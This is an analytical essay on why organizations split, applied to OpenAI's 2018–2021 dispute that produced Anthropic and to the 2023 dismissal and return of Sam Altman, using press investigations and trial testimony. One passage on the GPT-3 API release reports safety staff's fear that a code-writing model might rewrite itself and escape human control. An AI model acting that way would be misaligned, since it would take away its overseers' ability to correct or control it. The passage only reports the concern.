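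Comparing the drawbacks of staying and leaving explains when leaving is worthwhile, but people seldom leave the first time they lose an argument. *The formation of breakaway organizations* (Dyck and Starke, 1999) identifies six stages, based on interviews at 11 organizations where a group had walked out. The organization starts in relative harmony. Someone then introduces a conflicting idea, and a group develops it. Once the idea gains legitimacy, the organization begins to change. The change alarms other members, who resist it. Some event then polarizes the two sides and leads to intense conflict. Finally, one group finds a justification for leaving and goes.

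Dyck and Starke also studied three organizations where a group nearly left but did not. In these, an event brought people back together instead of polarizing them. The result was what the researchers call dissonant harmony, in which members stay together despite their remaining differences. Three cases are too few to show how reliably this works, and people may describe a quarrel's turning points differently once they know how it ended. Still, a lab would do best to step in while one side is resisting, before an incident forces everyone to choose. This fits the research on faultlines, which found that differences did the most harm after they had become active.

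Churches are a common subject for this research because congregations split often enough to compare. *Upheavals in Congregations* (1996) covers 11 self-governing congregations that some members had left to found another. The main causes were governance and doctrine. AI labs have similar disputes over who controls the company and how dangerous AI is. But a breakaway congregation can start again in a rented hall, whereas a group leaving a frontier lab needs investors, who influence whether the split happens and what the new company becomes.

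### Evaporative cooling

Unlike the models of leaving, evaporative cooling concerns the people who stay. The best-known account of it is *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who took the analogy from a method physicists use to cool trapped atoms.

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky suggests that some groups may seem to become more fanatical after an embarrassment because the doubters leave first, taking their moderating influence with them. The usual explanation was that individual believers hardened their views to avoid admitting a mistake. One of Yudkowsky's cases is the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand. Many members left after a scandal about her private life, and the remaining organization reportedly became more extreme. Another is a mailing list that moved to the left after a few members insulted its libertarians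 until most of them quit.

These are anecdotes, and another of his examples, the flying-saucer group in the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, no longer supports his argument. He cited a member who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to arrive, but *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) reports that the group's leader recanted and the group dissolved, so there was no hardened core left to explain. The arithmetic holds without this example, but the post does not show how often groups lose their doubters in this way or how much it matters.

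In an imaginary lab of 100 people, each person has a caution score from 0 to 10. Ten safety researchers score 9, 42 other employees score 6, and the remaining 48 score 3, for an average of 4.86. If the ten safety researchers leave, the average falls by less than half a point, to 4.40, even though the lab has lost its most cautious tenth.

Now suppose the lab votes on two releases, one risky and one milder. Everyone who scores 5 or more objects to the risky release, and everyone who scores 8 or more objects to the milder one. Under simple majority rule, a release needs approval from more than half of those voting. Under the veto rule, it also needs approval from most of the safety team. After the ten leave, managers refill the safety team with existing employees who score 6.

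| Release and rule | Before the ten leave | After the ten leave |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, simple majority | Delayed, 52 to 48 | Released, 48 to 42 |
| Risky, safety veto | Delayed | Delayed by the new safety team |
| Milder, simple majority | Released, 90 to 10 | Released, 90 to 0 |
| Milder, safety veto | Delayed | Released |

Under majority rule, the departure changes the result only when the vote is close. The ten could not have stopped the milder release by majority vote even if they had stayed. With a veto, they could have stopped both releases, so the lab loses more when they leave, and the outcome then depends on who replaces them. If managers had appointed people who score 3, or left the posts empty, the risky release would have gone ahead too, because a veto protects caution only while cautious people hold it.

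Real labs seldom put releases to a staff vote, so the vote count represents the balance of staff opinion that a chief executive has to face. The example also assumes that nobody changes their mind, so it probably understates how far opinion shifts when the most cautious members leave. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) discusses group polarization, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after talking to each other. Polarization among the remaining staff could add to the shift caused by the departures.

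Yudkowsky advised groups to wait well past the point where expelling a dissenter seems justified, because once that person is gone, the next most unusual member becomes the outsider. He also thought that one person who disagrees with everything makes milder critics feel safer, much as a lone challenger does in Nemeth's research. A reader objected that such a person might instead deter them, because nobody wants to resemble the office crank. Yudkowsky also thought technical groups had to exclude some people to get any work done, and said his theory had perhaps not served him well in practice.

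### When the harm falls on everyone

If the ten safety researchers all join one new company, the average caution across the two companies' staff is still 4.86. But the old lab's decisions have changed, and they can affect people who work for neither company. The models of staying and leaving mostly leave out these effects on outsiders. In Klepper and Thompson's model, a bad strategy lowers the value of the firm that adopts it, and a manager who has left is no longer affected.

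The example of the manager who believes in a caution level of 7 shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose she is right, and the square of each company's distance from 7 now measures its harm to the public. While she stays, with a quarter of the influence, the company chooses 4 and causes harm of 9. Then eager investors reduce the cost of starting a new company from 10 to 5, and she leaves. Her new company chooses 7 and causes no harm, but her old one goes back to 3 and causes harm of 16. Leaving was the right choice under the model's rule, but it raised the total harm to the public from 9 to 16.

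If she had no influence, the old company would have chosen 3 anyway, and her departure would not have harmed the public. So the case for staying depends on how much influence the safety faction has, and attending meetings is poor evidence of influence. The new company may also change how the old one behaves. If its example moved the old company back up to 4, the split would do no net harm, but if competition pushed the old company down to 2, harm would rise to 25. Klepper and Thompson deliberately left competition between the two firms out of their model, but economists who study races between firms start with it.

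Two other assumptions suit cars better than AI. A car maker with the wrong strategy lost sales, so it was clear within a few years whether the people who left had been right. An AI lab's sales are a much poorer test of its caution. Klepper and Thompson also thought that spinoffs could benefit society, partly because other firms, including the parent, copy their good ideas. They suggested limiting the contracts that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. But a breakaway AI lab's rivals can copy both its safety methods and whatever it discovers about making models more powerful.

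## OpenAI, 2018 to 2021: the disagreement that produced Anthropic

Anthropic is a spinoff of OpenAI in the economists' sense, and the disagreement that led to it developed over about three years. The disagreement was partly about the dangers of AI, but also about who would run OpenAI's research, who got the credit, and whether colleagues could trust what Sam Altman told them. Altman took over the leadership after Elon Musk left in early 2018.

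Most of the detail comes from two investigations published in spring 2026. The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for an article that To Vima republished. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker used internal documents, which according to Tech Brew include more than 200 pages of notes Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. Notes taken at the time are usually better evidence than memories, but Amodei was writing about his opponent in the dispute.

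### The groups inside OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to keep AI development free of the profit motive. Their approach needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, so in 2019 they created a capped-profit company under the nonprofit. *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with the journalist Karen Hao, who explained that this structure attracted both people who were excited about building and selling products and people who joined because they believed the nonprofit could stop the selling if it had to.

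Hao's book *Empire of AI* apparently describes three groups. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous website and a weak source, lists them as Exploratory Research, which made models more capable; Safety, which tried to prevent catastrophes; and Startup, which wanted to bring products to market quickly. Hao herself writes of a "Safety clan" in the chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025). Many of its members were early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest risks. Three groups fit the events better than two because a researcher could want to build bigger models without wanting to sell them soon.

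Amodei was such a researcher. Hao says he wanted to accelerate AI development while holding back its adoption. He joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and led safety research, then became research director and later vice president of research. He and his team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known. Fortune (2026) credits him with co-inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

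According to Hao, that technique, code generation and the research on scaling laws all began as safety projects. Scaling laws predict how much a model gains from scaling, which is useful both for estimating how soon dangerous systems might arrive and for raising money to build a bigger model. Many in the safety camp later felt that Altman had turned their work against its purpose. But they had also done more than most of their colleagues to speed up the field, so "safety against acceleration" only partly describes the quarrel. Not everyone saw Amodei as the cautious one, either. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* reports that Musk, by then outside the company, tweeted that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high".

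Amodei's circle was also close outside work. He had shared a house with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy. Daniela later joined OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined its board. Colleagues called the circle "the pandas". Its members shared family ties, friendship and worry about AI, a combination that could create a strong faultline within OpenAI.

One disagreement began at that house in early 2016, when Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued that AI developers had to tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei thought it was better to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that Amodei and Karnofsky did not want the public to know, and years later he still thought the exchange showed a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

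### Promises and threats to quit

In 2017 Musk, then the main funder, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to list what every employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the process was needlessly cruel.

That autumn, a policy adviser he had hired proposed that OpenAI help AI companies and governments to coordinate. This gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

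Accounts differ on how serious the plan was. The Journal's sources remembered a brief discussion, and Brockman has said he did not mean it seriously. *OpenAI #16*, Zvi's commentary on the New Yorker article, quotes passages in which executives grew more excited about the plan and discussed it with at least one potential donor. The executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at the time, thought Altman always gave more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. If he was right, the objections worked because the employees could quit.

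After Musk's departure, Altman and Amodei agreed that staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei promised to stay if neither man would be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could remove him if they thought he was doing a bad job. All three parties to the arrangement confirmed it to The New Yorker. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had volunteered it, while Altman disputed that he had offered it in exchange for the chief executive title. This is one of the better documented grievances, and it has little to do with AI risk.

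Another dispute began when Brockman wanted to join the language project, after the researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT models. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, refused, and offered to step down when Altman asked her to reconsider. At a staff meeting, her brother then listed reasons to keep Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences were being used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. This was process conflict, a disagreement over who does what, and both sides wanted the project to succeed.

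### The merge-and-assist clause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to stay at the cutting edge of capabilities, because it believed safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". People at OpenAI called this the merge-and-assist clause.

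The clause was meant to prevent a race in the last stage of development, when there might be no time for safety precautions. Two labs close to AGI would each have a reason to skip tests, and a careful lab could remove that pressure by dropping out and helping the other, but not by caution alone. But the charter names no outside judge. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, how close it was to success and what help to offer, so keeping the promise would depend on whoever was running OpenAI at that point.

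When OpenAI negotiated an investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to preserve this clause. He probably put it first because Microsoft would be paying for a lead in AI that OpenAI had promised to surrender in some circumstances. Altman agreed to the demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

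Amodei says that he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, and that he then read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this, but he does not dispute that the provision existed. The claim that he denied it comes only from Amodei's side.

Amodei's figure may overstate how much the provision damaged the clause. Despite its nickname, the clause does not mention a merger. OpenAI could stop training new models and lend its researchers to a rival while remaining a separate company. Microsoft's power over mergers would have prevented the most complete form of help but left others open, unless the rest of the contract restricted those too. The provision may have done more damage to Amodei's trust than to the clause, since Altman had agreed to his first demand and the final contract weakened it.

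Karnofsky, a board member, also objected to the new corporate structure, which he thought badly undervalued the nonprofit, but the board went ahead with it. Notes from the time record that he voted against it, while the official minutes record an abstention. The New Yorker reported that his recorded vote was changed, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer for the board warned that a vote against might invite investigation. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember him abstaining.

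OpenAI kept the charter for years afterwards. In June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise to superhuman AI. Farrow and Marantz observed that this was arguably when the charter's promise to step aside should apply. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports.

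### From the Microsoft deal to the departure

Amodei also felt that Altman played down his contribution. He had been angry in 2018 to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and he resented hearing Brockman discuss the charter on a podcast when he had done more of the work on it. In 2019 he asked to become vice president of research. Altman told the board by email that November that Amodei would report directly to him and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman added that Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects that others wanted to bet on, so the promotion gave him more authority but left him less free to object.

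A few months later, Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from a senior executive, so Daniela brought her in, and the executive said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having made the claim, and the siblings began shouting at him. The Journal's reporting and Amodei's notes agree on most of this, although both may rely on some of the same people. Altman told The New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused the pair only of "political behavior".

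Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that Amodei and other researchers went to the board to try to have Altman removed, and left after they failed. The Times cites three people familiar with the attempt but does not date it precisely. Altman's suspicion had some basis if they approached the board before the scene in the conference room, but if they did so afterwards, his accusation may have helped to cause the attempt.

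By March 2020 the executives were on such bad terms that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He had first shown the text to Altman, who thought it "tough but fair". She answered point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review. The reviews were meant to calm the group but gave people who distrusted one another more to fight about, much as the research on trust and conflict would predict.

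The dispute over releasing GPT-3 was more plainly about safety. OpenAI planned to offer the model through an API, which lets other companies use a model without receiving a copy of it. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, explains that safety staff were alarmed by how well GPT-3 wrote code and feared that such a program might eventually rewrite itself and escape human control. OpenAI released the API in June 2020 anyway. The safety staff kept asking for tighter controls and mostly lost. GPT-3 did not rewrite itself, and an API lets a developer cut off customers who misuse the model, which is impossible once the model itself is published. But the objectors also worried about the precedent, and the commercial release did draw other large companies into building language models.

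Towards the end of 2020, a group formed around Amodei to start a new company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which hope to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address AI's wider dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

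### Who left and where they went

OpenAI (2020) announced the departure on December 29 in friendly terms. Altman said he looked forward to working with the new project, and Amodei told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. The company said Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. The Journal counted the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others, and Fortune counted a dozen.

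Commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, pieced together most of the departing employees' names. The table also includes what colleagues and observers later wrote about those employees' jobs.

| Work at OpenAI | People | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Anthropic |
| GPT-3 engineering and scaling research | Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish | Anthropic |
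| Interpretability | Chris Olah | Anthropic |
| Policy | Jack Clark, Amanda Askell, Danny Hernandez | Anthropic |
| Other technical staff | Tom Henighan, Benjamin Mann, Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic |
| Leadership of the alignment team | Paul Christiano | Nonprofit research |

Christiano left in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Some other safety-minded staff went to Redwood Research, also a nonprofit. People can leave a lab without creating a competitor, as these staff did, but they give up the ability to train frontier models themselves.

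OpenAI's alignment team lost fewer people than accounts of a safety exodus imply. An OpenAI researcher wrote in 2022 that of the seven people on the main team at the time of the split, four were still there and none had gone to Anthropic. Most of OpenAI's interpretability research, however, had stopped after Olah left. Others objected that the count was accurate but misleading, because it left out senior people who had guided the team and the many engineers who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but did not work on it full time. One of these critics had heard that two of the company's four best engineers left with Amodei. The researcher added a note to the post saying that the number did not give a complete picture.

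OpenAI also hired replacements, including Jan Leike to lead the alignment team. By 2022 the same researcher put the staff at roughly 100 people in capabilities research, 30 in alignment and 15 in policy. A critic thought only about ten were doing real safety work. Hao writes that the growing AI safety movement supplied new recruits to both companies. These recruits offset some of the evaporative cooling at OpenAI, but they had none of the standing Amodei had gained by building the company's main product.

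After the departures, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships, and described safety as a key part of her job. A senior executive was now responsible for safety, but she also had to deliver products.

### What the objectors achieved by staying

Amodei's side won several disputes about people and projects. They kept Brockman off the language project, and Amodei got his promotion. The threat of resignations helped end the plan to sell AGI to governments. They did much worse on commercial decisions. Altman accepted their demand about the merge-and-assist clause, but the contract then undercut it. OpenAI also went ahead with the API over the safety staff's objections.

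In Klepper and Thompson's model, a manager with enough influence stays. Amodei had a great deal of influence over what OpenAI built but much less over the terms on which it raised money and sold its work, a difference that a single measure of influence doesn't capture. His success with GPT-3 also made the commercial decisions, where he had the least influence, more important.

Amodei's final demands look like a bid for power, since they concerned his reporting line and a colleague he disliked, and the Journal treats rivalry over power and credit as part of the reason for the split. But someone who thinks the chief executive breaks promises about safety also has a reason to want direct access to the board. Amodei wrote in his notes that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and Hao reports that he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity, where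 others might have seen ordinary business manoeuvring. According to NDTV, he has since described the split as a difference of vision. Later retellings can simplify it further. Fortune says he worried about the scaling up of ChatGPT, but OpenAI released ChatGPT about two years after he left.

Distrust explains more of the record than disagreement over safety policy does. Amodei wanted to build larger models as much as Altman did, and the alignment researchers, who had at least as much professional reason to worry about safety, did not follow him to Anthropic. Safety still mattered to many who left. One former OpenAI researcher recalled that safety-minded staff had often resisted decisions that sped up AI, and that this resistance was connected with many of the departures. Some of those who left had worked closely with Amodei and joined his company, while others with the same worry went to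 a nonprofit or stayed at OpenAI.

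## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses Sam Altman and reverses

Amodei and his allies had to persuade Altman because, unlike OpenAI's board, they could not overrule him. On November 17, 2023, four directors, some of whom worried about the dangers of AI, dismissed him as chief executive. He returned within a week, and three of the four lost their seats.

The best evidence about the dismissal is the sworn testimony of former directors and executives in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 and that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Their testimony is stronger evidence than the anonymous briefings of 2023, but it also served Musk, who owns a competing lab. His lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports.

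### The board's authority

The nonprofit's board kept control of OpenAI's capped-profit company when it was created in 2019. OpenAI announced that the company's primary duty was to advance the charter, and required investors and employees to sign agreements saying so. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the operating agreement, under which the mission and charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." Microsoft had no seat on the board, although its investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The independent directors held no shares, so they would not lose money by slowing the company down.

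The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." Three directors then left in 2023 for separate reasons, which reduced the board from nine members to six, so Sutskever needed only three allies for a majority. Those allies were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

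### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever told the three independent directors about his concerns, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman, expecting that Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman.

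Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever checked little of what she told him. He wrote, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked that executive about it. "It didn't occur to me," he said of not speaking to the people the memo named. He testified that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

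One accusation directly concerned safety. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo included this episode, which involved GPT-4 Turbo. In his deposition, he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review.

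The directors had other complaints. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report testimony that Altman had not been fully candid with the board about his interest in an OpenAI start-up fund. An article Toner published in October 2023 also caused a quarrel. It criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but that director denied it. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing Toner, but a few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

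Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates suggests a weakness in this process. The directors heard a detailed case for dismissal from someone who wanted it, but nobody was responsible for finding evidence against it. Toner acknowledged in her testimony that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to respond before the vote.

### The dismissal

The Verge (2026) reports that the four directors signed the decision on November 16. They announced it the next day. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned within hours, followed by three senior researchers.

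The board had not consulted investors or customers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he knew nothing of the dismissal in advance, according to Courthouse News. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way." He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Altman and Brockman, meanwhile, were winning over the staff. McCauley testified that the directors heard the two men were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati, whose evidence filled the memo, did not defend the decision. She said Altman had at times deceived her, but she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*,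 2026).

At a meeting that weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the charter, which puts humanity's benefit before the company's survival. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he was sure these did not qualify. Employees were already talking about working elsewhere, so OpenAI's collapse would probably have moved the work to another company rather than stopped it.

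### The approach to Anthropic

On the Saturday after the dismissal, or possibly the Sunday, the directors discussed combining OpenAI with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Sutskever testified that the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He joined a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended quickly.

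Accounts differ about who wanted the merger. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. In a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner said that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. At the trial, she said that the board's options were difficult and that making Dario Amodei chief executive had been one worth considering. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Reuters, 2023) cited two people briefed on the matter who said the board had approached Amodei and he had declined both the job and the merger.

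A merger would have reversed the 2020 split and removed one competitor from the race. But it would have required the two sides to trust each other again during a crisis, and it would have put Amodei in charge of a staff that had just rebelled on Altman's behalf. The directors also needed a new leader by Monday, which was not the situation the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter was written for. That clause was meant to apply when a careful rival was close to building AGI.

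### The staff letter

On Sunday, the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group there. On Monday, OpenAI's employees wrote to the board that they might join the two men at Microsoft, which had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reports that they would leave "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned.

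FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of about 770. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* later reported more than 700, and the final figure usually given is 745, or about 97 percent of staff. Sutskever also signed, and Fortune reports that he testified he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

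Support this broad does not necessarily mean that OpenAI no longer had much of a safety faction, because a safety researcher could have had reason to sign without wanting Altman back. Suppose she would most like OpenAI to stay intact under a new chief executive, would next prefer OpenAI under Altman, and would least like the same staff working at Microsoft. Once she expects most of her colleagues to leave, her first choice is no longer available, and signing gives her the best chance of avoiding the worst outcome. Some employees may therefore have signed because of what they expected their colleagues to do.

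Some people may also have signed out of fear. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had worried about retaliation if they did not support Altman. Others had money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that investors were withdrawing from a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

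### Altman's return

By November 22, Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Lawrence Summers, an economist, joined him on the board. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats. The new board hired a law firm to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." He then rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report of the investigation.

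The reversal restored stability by averting the threatened mass resignation, but it also raised concerns about safety oversight. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, The Mendocino Voice reports. OpenAI lost many of its safety staff over the next two years.

### A clash of factions or a dispute about honesty

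Many people at the time saw the dismissal as a fight between those who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to speed it up. Shear, who helped negotiate Altman's return, disagreed in a later interview. He said Altman and the board did not differ significantly about how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. He thought the dismissal had nothing to do with such views, although he acknowledged that he could not know what anyone was thinking.

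Most of the sworn testimony supports him. Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," and said other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. The Standard reported that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she thought Altman was honest by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." In one of Sutskever's examples, Altman had told him and another research leader conflicting things about how the company would be run, a dispute about authority that could have happened at a company in any industry.

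Sutskever is also hard to place in a safety faction allied with Anthropic. In his memo, he faulted Altman for not giving Amodei a clear answer in their earlier dispute, but he thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and Altman should have rejected them.

There is less evidence for a factional dispute, but it is not negligible. In a 2022 memo to Altman, Murati complained that the company's approach was to "do-everything and do it fast." Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had expressed extreme concern that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But McCauley also linked her doubts about oversight to safety, saying that the stakes were about to get much higher.

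Not everyone who worried about safety sided with the board. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, supported Altman and published a long defence of Altman's record two days after his return. In 2019 Achiam had strongly opposed selling AI, and in 2020 he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing a product was a terrible idea. Altman responded by asking for his advice. Achiam had since come to think that releasing the API and ChatGPT had taught developers a great deal about safety and had let the public take part in "a negotiation between stakeholders about acceptable risk." He signed the staff letter because the board had made no case for its decision.

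Achiam, who disclosed that he had a financial interest in OpenAI, said Altman had always been candid with him, and he repeated this at the trial. He suggested that Altman understands other people's positions so well that they mistake his understanding for a promise. This could explain some of the contradictory assurances people remembered, but it doesn't explain the claim that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review very well, if Murati remembered that correctly.

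Distrust of Altman is the better explanation for the dismissal, but it had consequences for safety because the directors had no laboratory of their own and relied on him and his staff to tell them what models could do and which checks they had passed. A director who thought AI might cause a catastrophe also had more reason to act on doubts about Altman's honesty. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

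### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had filed his claims against OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors deliberated for about two hours. Because they decided the case on timing, they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Altman had lied to the board, or whether the company tested its models properly. At the trial, Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest.

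### Why legal authority failed

The board had the right to choose OpenAI's chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for that person. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders," people or firms with a large stake in a company's future profits that also supply something it cannot do without. The employees supplied scarce skills, and Microsoft supplied most of the money and computing power. OpenAI's structure protected the board from shareholders who might sue or vote against it, but not from Microsoft and the employees, who could leave together.

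Leaving a company is usually hard, and in Klepper and Thompson's model this keeps many dissatisfied managers in place. Microsoft removed almost all of the difficulty by offering OpenAI's employees jobs under Altman and computing power. Nadella testified that he feared Altman and Brockman would found a new competitor, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology." He had also publicly assured customers that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Threatening to leave had earlier helped objectors stop the plan to sell AGI to governments, but in 2023 Altman's supporters were the ones able to make that threat.

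A more competent board might have done better by checking the memo's claims, hearing Altman's reply, securing Murati's support and giving the staff concrete reasons. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, employees who dislike a leader's choice still work hard for it when they believe the evidence supports it, but OpenAI's employees had little evidence to judge by. But preparing openly would have given Altman time to organize resistance, which is why Sutskever insisted on secrecy. Secrecy let the board act but left it with hardly anyone prepared to defend the decision. Because the board both made mistakes and had a weak bargaining position, this one case cannot show whether a well-run dismissal would have succeeded.

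### What a safety veto needs

The earlier example of a safety team that could block releases assumed that everyone else would obey, which can't be taken for granted after November 2023. A veto holds only while the people a lab depends on would rather obey it than leave. If a rival will hire the whole staff and let them continue the same project, the veto may only move the danger to a company where nobody has a veto.

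Blocking a single release would probably provoke less resistance than removing a popular chief executive. Employees would keep their leader and most of the value of their shares, and the safety team could point to a specific test result. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement the company adopted in October 2025, which includes this narrower power. A foundation can appoint and remove the directors of a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission), and the foundation's safety committee can halt releases. This power would be hardest to use if it meant a long delay while a competitor took the lead, because employees and investors would then have much more to gain by leaving.

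Investors can also press for changes to the body that holds the veto. In late 2024, OpenAI's investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit company.

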